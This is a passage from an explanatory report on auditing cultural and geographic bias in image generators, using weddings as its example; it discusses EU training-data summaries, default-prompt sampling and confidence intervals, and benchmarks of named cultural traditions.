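Outsiders cannot run any of these searches for most commercial generators because they cannot see the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes "diverse datasets" that include public internet material and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation*, provided for California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, lists similarly broad categories. Neither description is detailed enough to estimate how many images of Yoruba weddings the data contains.

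The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for this summary, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, which it describes as a minimum baseline. The requirement took effect that August. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers that take data from the web must list the websites that supplied the most data.

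According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries are meant to make training data more transparent and to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. They were not designed for cultural audits. An auditor can still look for clues in them, but two published examples contain few.

Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers a family of models trained on more than a billion images. In the languages field, the company writes that its sources "include both European and non-European languages". It lists the most relevant domain names as .com, .org and .net "as well as other global sites". Sites all over the world use these endings, so readers can't tell from them where the sources are located.

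Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), for Firefly Image Model 5, is more specific. It lists Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and a later version of Open Images, the collection in which Shankar and colleagues found that a third of the locatable pictures were American. That finding is weak evidence about Firefly's data as a whole. The version they examined had about 9 million images, which would be less than 1 per cent of the more than a billion Adobe reports using. Much of the rest could come from licensed material whose origins the summary does not give. The form has an open field for other relevant characteristics of the data, where a developer could describe geography, but Adobe entered "N/A".

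Confidentiality is another obstacle. In the *MAI Image 2.6 Data Summary*, Microsoft withholds the names of some data suppliers because its contracts with them are confidential.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries on transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 that the group has found, including some still awaiting a grade. It also lists 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, need a summary but do not appear to have one, among them Google's Imagen 4 Fast. The grades for image generators range widely:

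| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D |
| Midjourney models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

A summary can get a good grade without helping readers assess cultural coverage. Firefly gets a B+ for usefulness, but Adobe's summary for Image Model 5 gives no breakdown by country.

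Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating whether providers have met the rules on summaries. Regulatory pressure may produce better lists of websites, but it is less likely to produce counts of wedding traditions, which the published forms do not cover.

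Open datasets can give some idea of what closed ones contain. Basu and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 most frequent countries were the same in all three English datasets they studied, even though Google had collected one with its own web crawlers. A closed dataset built from the English-language web may well have a similar skew. However, the researchers say they do not know how far their findings extend to such data, and a developer that buys large photo archives could have a quite different mix of countries.

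An auditor with access to the developer can ask for summary figures instead of the dataset: the share of captions in each language and the number of captions that contain each name on the list of traditions, before and after filtering. The developer could provide these without releasing any images or naming a supplier.

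## Testing what is drawn when no culture is named

Even when a developer keeps its training data secret, an auditor can ask the generator for "a wedding" a few hundred times and count the traditions in the pictures. This default test needs only ordinary access to the system.

### Running the test

The test begins with the exact words in the auditor's claim, here "a wedding". Near-synonyms such as "a marriage ceremony" and "people getting married" are also worth testing, but counted separately, because a small change of wording can reverse the result. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for pictures of unspecified people, 400 for each of four wordings. A face-analysis program classified 99.2 per cent of the people drawn for "a human being" as men, but 27.5 per cent of those drawn for "someone".

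Researchers often add "photorealistic" or "high definition" to the prompt to avoid cartoons. Few users type those words, and they may change which weddings appear, so the auditor should leave them out or test with and without them. Translating the prompt also changes the test, since a model's default wedding may differ between English and Hindi.

Each picture should come from its own request, in a new session, with new random noise. Some products return four pictures at once, and all four may share one revised prompt. If that prompt mentions a white gown, all four will probably show one, so the auditor learns little more from them than from a single picture. Chat products can also carry over details from earlier messages, so a question about a trip to Jaipur could affect a wedding picture requested later.

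The auditor should keep everything except the noise fixed, including the model version, picture size, quality setting and, where the system lets users set them, guidance and the number of steps. For a commercial product, the default settings are the best choice because most users never change them. The auditor should choose the number of pictures in advance, since stopping as soon as the count looks striking would exaggerate the result. The auditor should also record the dates, because companies update their models.

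The auditor saves the revised prompt with every picture. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) did this for three commercial systems in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. Google's Imagen 4 revised "a couple" to a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, with the woman in a white sundress. DALL-E 3 revised "a family" to a picnic in a park, with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. A similar revision of "a wedding" could produce guests of many backgrounds at a white-gown ceremony, so the auditor should record the wedding tradition separately from people's apparent ethnicity.

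Auditors can't count on seeing the revised text. Around March 2026, xAI's system began returning an empty string in that field, and Urman and colleagues had to drop it from their study. The default test still works without the text, but it can't show whether the gown came from the reviser or the image model. With GPT Image 1.5, developers can also select the language model that revises the prompt, so auditors must hold that setting constant and report it. They also need a rule for refusals. Urman's team tried each refused prompt up to five times before recording it as blocked.

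A coder then gives each picture one of four labels:

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A tradition on the list | The picture shows the signs that people from that tradition described | A couple walks around a fire under a canopy |
| Mixed | The picture shows clear signs of two or more traditions | A bride in a white gown wears a flower garland and stands beside a fire |
| Other | The picture shows a recognisable tradition that the list lacks | A couple wears matching birch-bark crowns in a ceremony that the coder can identify |
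| Cannot tell | The picture shows too little to decide | Two hands with rings fill the frame |

Without a "cannot tell" label, coders have to guess, and they are likely to guess the tradition they know best. They also need a rule for white clothing that isn't a Western gown, such as a Shinto bride's kimono. The coding sheet should have room for the signs the coder relied on, so that a second coder can check the decision. Distorted pictures stay in the count under "cannot tell", because discarding them could change the shares if the system garbles some traditions more than others.

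### What 200 pictures can establish

The table below shows the results of an invented audit of 200 pictures of "a wedding", with traditions grouped by region. The last row contains one mixed picture and one that the coder could not identify.

| | Pictures | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-gown ceremony | 184 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| South Asian ceremony | 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| East Asian ceremony | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
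| Other | 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

The true share is the share the auditor would find in an unlimited number of pictures made under the same settings, and a sample of 200 gives an estimate of it. If the auditor repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true share.

The table uses the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* in *n* pictures, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

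[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 200, this gives 0.912 ± 0.038, or about 87 to 95 per cent. A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 88 to 96 per cent, but it works badly for rare results. For the two pictures in the last row, its lower limit is below zero.

These figures clearly show that the system defaults to white-gown weddings. If half of real weddings are white-gown weddings, the figures also support the claim that the system draws them at least 15 percentage points more often than couples hold them, because even the lower end of the interval is well above the required 65 per cent.

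The same figures are much weaker evidence of whether the model exaggerates its training data. If 90 per cent of a random sample of 400 training pictures show a white gown, the output is 2 points higher, but the interval for that difference is about −3 to +7 points. The auditor would need several thousand pictures of each kind to detect such a small difference reliably.

None of the 200 pictures shows a Yoruba wedding, but the system may still draw one occasionally. If the true share is *q*, the chance that none of the 200 pictures shows one is (1 − *q*)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 1.5 per cent, so the auditor can report with 95 per cent confidence that the share is at most about 1.5 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures. To lower it to 0.5 per cent, the auditor would need about 600 pictures with no Yoruba wedding among them.

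An auditor can apply the same limit to a group of traditions if the plan included that group from the start. If the plan groups all the African traditions on the list and none of them appears, their combined share is probably below 1.5 per cent. Grouping traditions after seeing which ones are missing would make the limit look stronger than it is.

All these intervals assume 200 independent pictures. If the auditor instead made 50 requests for four pictures each, and the four always showed the same tradition, the effective sample size would be 50. The interval for the white gown would then widen to between 81 and 97 per cent.

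Unclear pictures can matter more than sampling error. If 160 of 200 pictures show a white gown and the coder can't classify another 30, the white-gown share could be anywhere from 80 per cent (if none of the 30 show one) to 95 per cent (if all do), before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the 30 gives 94 per cent, which assumes that they resemble the rest. The auditor should report the full range.

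### What people in 27 countries recognised

In an early study of defaults, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked people how familiar the pictures looked instead of counting traditions. They tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, both now long out of date, on ten common nouns from image captions: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. They excluded nouns such as "sky" and "sun" for things that look much the same everywhere.

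The researchers recruited 540 people in 27 countries through two crowdsourcing sites. Each person rated 80 pictures, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"), on how well they reflected what the same thing looks like where that person lives. Half the pictures came from prompts that named no country, such as "high definition image of a wedding". The other half came from prompts that named the participant's own country, such as "high definition image of a typical wedding in India". The researchers included four trick questions, such as one about apples with a picture of mangoes, to catch people who were not paying attention.

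The table shows average scores across both models and all ten nouns for some of the countries.

| | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.23 | 3.74 | 0.51 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
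| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

With no country in the prompt, only the United States and India scored above 3. Naming the country raised the average score for all 27 countries, least for the United States and most for Japan. This would be expected if the default images already looked American, since adding "in the United States" would then change little.

The gain may not come from the country name alone. The longer prompt also contained the word "typical", and participants found its pictures more realistic on average. They said realism had moderately affected their ratings. The gain averaged 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. Even with the country named, 14 of the 27 countries scored between 3 and 3.5, so users could not fully correct the default by typing where they lived.

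The study reports no separate score for weddings in either the paper or its supplement. Weddings appear only in its sample question, which shows a wedding picture to an Indian participant, and in figures covering several countries. The only noun with separate scores for different countries is "house". When the prompt named no country, DALL-E 2's houses scored 3.95 in the United States and Canada and 2.09 elsewhere. The researchers released their pictures and ratings, so an auditor could calculate the wedding scores. But each participant saw only four wedding pictures made without a country name, two from each model, which is far too few to establish a default.

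Familiarity ratings also measure something different from a count of traditions. Greek brides commonly wear white gowns, but an Orthodox ceremony with wedding crowns looks different from a ceremony on an American lawn. A Greek participant could reasonably give the lawn wedding a low rating, while a coder using a single "white gown" entry would count the two as the same. Greece's average of 1.94 may be due more to the images of houses and beaches than to those of weddings.

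### India's high score and Africa's absence

India's high score is surprising because people criticise these systems for drawing only the West. India came first for DALL-E 2, with 3.44 against 3.24 for the United States. Basu and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain many images from populous countries, since scores correlated with population (0.64) but hardly at all with income per person (−0.03). That correlation covers only 27 countries, and the two most populous of them, India and the United States, have the two highest scores.

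Other explanations are possible. People in different countries may use a five-point scale differently, and Indians who take online surveys may live in places that look more like the pictures than where most Indians live. Participants in India also reported that realism affected their ratings, with a higher score (4.16 out of 5) than in any other country. The average could be high because the roads and parks looked familiar, even if the weddings scored low. The study therefore does not show that Indian weddings appeared often when the prompt named no country.

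There is much less data for Africa. South Africa was the only African country with enough responses, so its score of 2.74, the fourth highest, can't be treated as a score for the continent. The researchers tried to reach people in 88 countries, but got three responses from Kenya, two from Nigeria, one from Namibia and none from several others, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Senegal. The people whose weddings seldom appear in the English captions of training data were also largely missing from the test. The crowdsourcing sites had few participants in many poorer countries, so a larger budget alone might not have fixed this.

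### Which country the default most resembles

*Exposing Blindspots*, first released in October 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026, compares the pictures that models generate from the same prompts with and without a country named. Its test of image generation covers five open models and six countries: China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The researchers wrote prompts for 36 subjects, including "Bride and groom", each in three versions: traditional, modern and with no period stated.

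To compare the results, *Exposing Blindspots* uses CLIP, the model that developers also use to filter training data. The calculation has four steps:

1. The researchers reduce each picture's CLIP embedding to two numbers, which capture the two main ways in which one model's pictures differ.
2. A program sorts the pictures into clusters of similar ones.
3. For each country, and for the pictures with no country, the researchers calculate what share falls into each cluster.
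4. They compare each pair of results using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of shares are identical. They convert it into a proximity score, on which a higher number means more alike, and average the score over the five models.

If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the American pictures fell into three clusters, and the pictures made with no culture named split 48, 32 and 20, the two groups would score as very close. A country whose pictures split 15, 25 and 60 would score as much further away.

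Of the 21 possible pairs, the United States pictures and the unspecified pictures were the closest, at 0.892 (95 per cent interval 0.844 to 0.931). China and Korea came next at 0.888, then Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The intervals overlap heavily, so the exact order of these pairs is uncertain. Still, the result varied little across the models, which makes it better evidence of a common default than a few striking pictures would be.

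The 0.892 score combines all 36 subjects, so it doesn't measure "Bride and groom" alone. For that subject, the paper shows a few examples from two models, in which the American and unspecified couples look almost identical. The unspecified pictures were closest to those for the United States among only six countries, none of them in Europe or Latin America. Pictures of a white-gown wedding in France or Brazil might have matched just as well.

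The clusters may also be too coarse to separate traditions. A couple in red silk and a couple in a white gown and black suit could land in the same cluster of formally dressed pairs, and the score would not reflect the difference. Basu and colleagues used CLIP's image embeddings to predict people's ratings from the most similar picture already rated, and the predictions were less accurate than guessing 3 every time. They had only four rated pictures to match against for each noun and country, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the embeddings miss cultural differences.

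India again stands out because its pictures were often closest to the American ones or to those made with no culture named. This could mean that the default includes some Indian features or that the models draw India in an American way. The researchers suggest the second, but the proximity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also scored each picture by whether it was closer to a "traditional" or a "modern" reference point. In all five models, pictures of the United States and pictures from prompts that named no country leaned modern, while pictures of other countries showed no consistent lean. Pictures of religious rituals usually leaned traditional, but often leaned modern when the prompt named the United States or no country. An auditor could check for the same pattern in weddings by recording whether each ceremony looks traditional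 or modern.

Three of the five models are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen-Image, HiDream.ai's HiDream-I1 and StepFun's NextStep-1. The other two are Stable Diffusion 3.5, from Stability AI in Britain, and FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs in Germany. None comes from an American company, so a developer's location does not explain the default. Shared English-language web data is a plausible cause, but the study did not examine training data. The prompts were also in English, and a Chinese model might have a different default when prompted in Chinese.

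### Weddings and commercial products

In a smaller study, *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1 on 160 topics, including "people getting married". They generated more than 50 pictures per topic, and several people labelled them. Flux-1 drew mostly white couples in Western settings.

This is close to the default test, except that each topic combined several wordings, which could have different defaults, and the researchers discarded distorted or unclear pictures. The sample is also small for rare traditions. If none of 50 pictures shows a Yoruba wedding, the true share could still be almost 6 per cent. The researchers also collected 8,000 pictures from Google Image Search for the same prompts. An auditor could use a similar comparison to check whether a generator's weddings are more alike than those a web search returns.

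Tests of recent commercial generators have concentrated on people. Balestri generated 1,600 pictures with each of GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, using the versions available in January 2026; OpenAI has since released newer image models. A face-analysis program labelled about 96 per cent of the people in Gemini's pictures and 97 per cent of those in GPT's as white. It labelled nobody in Gemini's pictures as Black, which suggests that the label would apply to fewer than about 0.2 per cent of the model's pictures overall. The program can misread faces, and Balestri treats its labels as estimates.

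About 94 per cent of the people Gemini drew were women, whereas 71 per cent of those GPT drew were men. Two companies' products can therefore share one default and differ sharply on another, so a count of Gemini's weddings would be a poor guide to GPT's.

Urman and colleagues come closer to testing culture, with 280 everyday prompts on 14 topics that include relationships and celebrations. In all three commercial systems, the revised prompts for the United States were the most similar to those with no country. But the researchers analysed only one picture per prompt, which is too few to establish the default for any single prompt. Neither study of commercial systems includes a count of wedding traditions, so there is still no figure for a current product to compare with the invented 92 per cent.

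## Testing traditions that are named in the prompt

A system that never draws a Bengali wedding for the prompt "a wedding" may still draw one well when asked for one. To find out, the auditor names the tradition in the prompt and checks how accurately the pictures show it. The wording matters because a system can fail with one name for a ceremony and succeed with another. The pattern of failures helps to show what is wrong.

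### A ladder of prompts for one ceremony

A prompt ladder is a series of prompts, each giving the model more information about one ceremony. The example here is *saat paak* ("seven circles"), the part of a Bengali Hindu wedding in which relatives carry the bride on a low wooden seat around the groom.

| Information given | Prompt | A picture passes if it shows | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
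| Country | "India" | A plausible scene from India | The system has learned little about the country's name |
| Country and event | "a wedding in India" | Any Indian wedding on the list | The default wedding outweighs the country's name |
| Ceremony's name | "saat paak" | Relatives carrying the bride around the groom | The system does not connect the name with the ceremony |
| Name and description | "saat paak, when relatives carry a Bengali bride around the groom on a low wooden seat" | The same | The system cannot assemble the scene even from instructions |
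| Local language | The same sentence in Bengali | The same | If the English version passed, the system handles Bengali poorly |

The country-only prompt provides a baseline by showing which markers the system attaches to India in general. If the same palace then appears behind every bride when the prompts name specific traditions, the auditor has evidence that the system is flattening the differences between those traditions.

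"A wedding in India" is a broad request, so a north Indian ceremony is a correct answer to it. If a model produced fifty north Indian ceremonies in a row, the repetition would be a problem even though each image was faithful to the prompt. Adding a country's name raised familiarity ratings in all 27 countries that Basu and colleagues surveyed, so most systems probably respond to "in India" to some extent.

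The bare name is a harder test. *Saat paak* is similar to *saat phere*, the circuits that many north Indian couples walk around a fire, and a system could easily draw one instead of the other. The auditor should also try the spellings that Bengali speakers use in English, such as "sat pak", before concluding that the system has not learned the name.

A system that succeeds when the prompt describes the wedding may simply be following the description. Two extra prompts can check this. One gives the description without the name. The other gives the name and most of the description but leaves out a sign that the Bengali participants listed, such as the groom's tall white hat, the *topor*. If the hat appears anyway, the system has probably learned something about Bengali weddings.

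Suppose the auditor makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and 4 are correct for the bare name, 30 for the name with a description, and 29 for the description alone. Adding the description to the name raises the pass rate by 52 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16. Adding the name to the description raises it by 2 points, with a margin of about 19, so there is no sign that the name helps. The system can draw the scene, but only for users who know what it looks like and describe it. Finding out why the name alone fails would require tests inside the model.

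In a commercial product, prompt revision can make these distinctions harder to see. A language model may add the wooden seat and the relatives to a prompt that only names "saat paak", so the image model never receives the name alone. That still counts as a success for the product, and the saved revised prompt will show where the details came from.

Testing 20 traditions with five prompts each and 50 pictures per prompt takes 5,000 pictures. An auditor with a smaller budget could start with the bare name and the full description, and use the other three prompts only for traditions that fail either of those.

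### What extra information changes

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries, drawn from Wikimedia's catalogue, with 50 in each of six groups: architecture, art, celebrations, fashion, food and people. Each artefact has a name, a category and a country, so a prompt can use the name alone ("An image of jiaozi") or add the category and country ("An image of jiaozi, a type of dumpling from China").

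Their main example is banku, which they class as a Ghanaian dumpling. The system drew a bank when given only the name, and a man when given the name and "Ghana". With the category added, it drew a dumpling, but a generic one that did not reflect Ghanaian cooking. The category specified what kind of thing to draw but not the details that make it banku. The prompt "Saat paak, a type of wedding ceremony from India" could likewise produce a generic Indian wedding, so the ladder describes the act instead of only classifying it.

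Adding information to the prompt, such as a country, does not always help. A jebena is a clay coffee pot, but DALL-E 3's pictures for "jebena, from Ethiopia" did not resemble pottery at all.

Rege and colleagues recruited three people from each artefact's country to judge pictures that three of the systems made from the artefact's name alone. The judges rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely it was that each picture showed the named artefact. The average scores were 2.18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.25 for FLUX.1 and 2.53 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, all between "slightly likely" and "somewhat likely". Cultural fidelity had improved much less than general image quality between the two Stable Diffusion models. Based on a public ranking, 3.5 Large would beat 1.5 in about 93 per cent of general quality contests, but it scored only about a third of a point higher here.

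The researchers also asked participants whether the thing in the picture could be found in their country. The answers show why an auditor should score this separately from whether the picture shows what the prompt named. The prompt "Hardangerbunad", the name of a Norwegian folk costume, produced a landscape of mountains and fjords. One Norwegian gave it 5 out of 5 for looking like Norway, but noted that it did not show a bunad. A *saat paak* prompt that produced a street in Kolkata could score well on the same question.

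One explanation for the failures is that some artefacts are rarely named in the training captions. The training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are public, so the team could count how often each artefact's name appears in them. The correlation between that count and people's scores was 0.40 for celebrations and 0.59 for food. It was only 0.04 for art, perhaps because most of the named artworks hardly appear in the captions.

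The celebrations group does not include weddings. Its five categories are carnivals, New Year celebrations, spring festivals, Christmas food and harvest food, and the last two are really tests of food.

### Objects from ten countries

Most benchmarks of named traditions use prompts that name objects. CUBE, released in 2024 by Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, has 1,000 artefacts in three groups from eight countries, according to Rege and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) introduced CultDiff, which covers buildings, clothing and food from ten countries. They listed 50 names in each of these three categories for each country and put them into simple prompts such as "An image of Hanfu from Chinese clothing, realistic". Three people from each country compared pictures by Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion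 3 Medium and FLUX.1 with real photographs, and rated how well each picture matched its prompt.

For FLUX.1, the United States and the United Kingdom had the highest average match scores for buildings, food and clothing. The lowest scores, out of 5, were 2.28 for Azerbaijan's buildings, 1.55 for South Korea's food and 1.54 for Ethiopia's clothing. South Korea's low food score is surprising because its buildings and clothing ranked near the top for similarity to real photographs. A country's average can therefore hide a very low score in one area, and good scores for its clothing don't guarantee that its weddings will look right.

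Each country had only three raters, and nobody rated more than one country, so some of the gaps between countries may reflect strict or generous raters. China, for instance, often came last for similarity, although the researchers had classed it as an overrepresented culture. Any audit that asks people only about their own tradition has the same weakness. Comparing two systems on the same tradition, with the same raters, is safer than comparing two traditions.

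Bayramli and colleagues also tried detailed prompts written by GPT-4. These sometimes introduced false details, and simple prompts tended to give more accurate pictures. The description in the prompt ladder should therefore come from people who hold the tradition. If a language model writes it and wrongly puts the bride on a horse, auditors will count the mistake against the image model even though it followed the prompt.

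### Why a ceremony needs a test of actions

An object test can pass a picture that doesn't show the ceremony. Suppose the checklist for *saat paak* has eight signs: the bride's red sari, her headpiece, the betel leaves, the groom's white hat, his dhoti, the wooden seat, the relatives carrying the bride, and the groom standing at the centre. A studio portrait of a Bengali couple with the seat beside them shows the first six and scores 75 per cent. A picture with the same six signs in which the groom carries the bride gets the same score, though a Bengali guest would find it absurd.

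The participants' actions and positions identify the ceremony. An auditor can therefore ask whether the bride is on the seat, whether her relatives are holding it, and whether they are moving around the groom. A picture should have to meet all three conditions, however many correct garments it shows. The questions also have to suit a still image, which can show one moment of a circuit but not all seven circuits.

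*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) introduces CULTIVate, the largest test of this kind among the benchmarks described here. CULTIVate covers 576 social activities in 16 countries, including greetings, dances, games, meals, weddings and funerals. The prompt is always "A photorealistic photo of" an activity in a country. The researchers made ten pictures per prompt with each of three open models and one per prompt with each of three commercial models. CulturalFrames, from Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, also tests social practices, but uses only human ratings.

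To score the pictures, they first had language models list the details that people would expect to see, under five headings: background, clothing, objects, actions and spatial layout. A vision-language model then listed what each picture contained, and a program matched the two lists by the similarity of their wording. Three measures follow:

- *Alignment* is the share of expected details that appear in the pictures.
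- *Hallucination* is the share of details in the pictures that match nothing on the expected list.
- *Exaggeration* is how much more strongly a picture shows a stereotype, such as "giant flags", than real photographs of the same activity do. The program uses whichever listed stereotype exceeds the real photographs by the most.

The combined score for faithfulness is an average:

Faithfulness = [alignment + (1 − hallucination) + (1 − exaggeration)] / 3

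If four of ten expected details appear, half the details in the picture match nothing, and exaggeration is 0.06, the score is (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.94) / 3, or about 0.61. A fourth measure, diversity, is how much the expected details vary across ten pictures.

The table shows results for single pictures, with the five Global North countries (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States) before the slash and the eleven Global South countries after it.

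| | Alignment | Hallucination | Exaggeration | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.56 |
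| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.61 / 0.57 |

All six systems did better on the northern countries by every measure. They also tended to do best on activities that look similar everywhere, such as concerts and eating, and worst on distinctive ones such as celebrations.

The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. The expected list covers several versions of an activity, such as a family eating at a table or on the floor, and one picture cannot show them all, so an alignment of 0.36 does not mean that 64 per cent of the picture is wrong. A correct detail also counts as a hallucination if it is missing from the language models' lists. People who checked the lists marked about 90 per cent of the entries as correct, and only 26 of 378 reported that something was missing.

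Matching by wording may also miss the errors that matter most in a ceremony. The program could count "groom carrying the bride" and "relatives carrying the bride" as a match because the phrases are similar. Even so, the combined score correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings of faithfulness, not far below the 0.58 correlation between different people's ratings.

The human ratings and the automatic measures rank some countries differently. China was among the best countries on the automatic measures, but Chinese raters gave an average of 2.95 out of 5, below the average for the Global South. Nigeria was usually in the lower half on the automatic measures, yet Nigerian raters gave 3.53, more than French, German or Spanish raters did. Either the automatic lists suit some countries better than others, or raters in different countries apply different standards. As a group, though, the North scored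 higher than the South on both the automatic measures and the human ratings, which averaged 3.28 for the North and 3.04 for the South. The evidence that systems favour the North as a group is therefore stronger than the evidence about any one country.

Weddings are a small part of the benchmark. Malakouti and colleagues included one per country, so a north Indian ceremony can represent all of India. Each commercial system's result for an Indian wedding is based on a single picture. An auditor can reuse the five headings and the separate scores for missing, false and exaggerated details, but needs their own list of traditions and many more pictures.

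### Typical errors

Some systems depict the literal words in a tradition's name instead of the tradition itself. When Rege and colleagues asked for *pabellón criollo*, a Venezuelan dish, they got a pavilion. Malakouti and colleagues got pictures with real elephants for "elephant ant man", an Indonesian hand game similar to rock-paper-scissors. Auditors who relied on CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, would reward this mistake, because it rated the elephants above a more faithful picture on the strength of the word "elephant" in the prompt.

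In other cases the activity is recognisable but the clothes are wrong. A generated picture of South Africa's gumboot dance, which is named after the rubber boots that miners wore, showed the dancers in fur leggings. A similar mistake would be to show the groom at a Bengali wedding in a Punjabi turban.

Models also mix up neighbouring cultures, often by using one region's customs to represent a whole country. In Malakouti and colleagues' pictures of celebrations, the most exaggerated details included Zulu beadwork for South Africa, Balinese gates for Indonesia and Alpine hats for Germany, each of which belongs to only part of the country. Their method can find only stereotypes that a language model has already proposed, so it may miss less famous mix-ups, such as a Bengali bride walking around a north Indian fire.

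The coding sheet should record these errors separately, as "wrong ceremony", "wrong dress", "wrong action" and "signs from another tradition". These labels are more useful to a developer than a single mark for failure, and one picture can receive several of them. The people who helped write the list should say which errors are serious, because a Bengali couple may care little about the pattern on a sari but a great deal about who carries the bride.

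### Changing the language of the prompt

Prompts in the local language can give misleading results, even though they seem the fairest test of a tradition because many of the people who practice it would use that language. A system may fail because it cannot process the language, or appear to succeed because the language alone prompts images of the place where it is spoken.

Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested the second possibility by setting the language of a prompt against its meaning. They asked seven models for people of 171 nationalities and other cultural identities in 14 languages, so that a prompt might request a German person in Finnish. For each picture they calculated:

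Score = similarity to the average picture of that identity − similarity to the average picture for that language

A positive score means the picture looks more like other pictures of Germans, whatever language the prompts were in. A negative score means it looks more like other pictures made from Finnish prompts, whoever they were meant to show.

Six of the seven models had a negative average, from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. The seventh, AltDiffusion, was trained on several languages and averaged about 0.05. Even AltDiffusion leaned towards the language of the prompt in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training had not covered. Each of the other six models had a "strong" tendency to follow the language of the prompt in at least two languages. That label is relative. It applies to the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations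 would receive it even if every effect were small.

One Stable Diffusion model put trees in more than 68 per cent of its pictures for Finnish prompts, although the prompts were for pictures of people from all over the world. More than 16 per cent of the descriptions of AltDiffusion's pictures for Hindi prompts mentioned a sari. A smaller test with houses instead of people gave similar scores, but the researchers did not test events.

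In a wedding audit, a red sari in response to a Bengali prompt is weak evidence that the system is following the prompt's meaning. The auditor can check by using a Bengali prompt for a Shinto wedding. If the bride still wears a red sari, the sari probably came from the language of the prompt. If the system draws a white kimono for the Shinto prompt and a correct *saat paak* for the original one, it is following the meaning.

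Newer systems seem to depend less on the prompt's language, at least for the social values their pictures convey. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 960 everyday scenes to six systems, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. They scored the pictures on scales from −1 to 1 for values such as whether people treated one another as equals. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese moved no scale by more than 0.09 on average. Changing the country named in the prompt from the United States to China moved the scale for acceptance of unequal authority by 0.31 in English and 0.28 in Chinese. In one example, a guest chatted face to face with his host in the picture set in the United States, but bowed slightly and offered an object with both hands in the one set in China.

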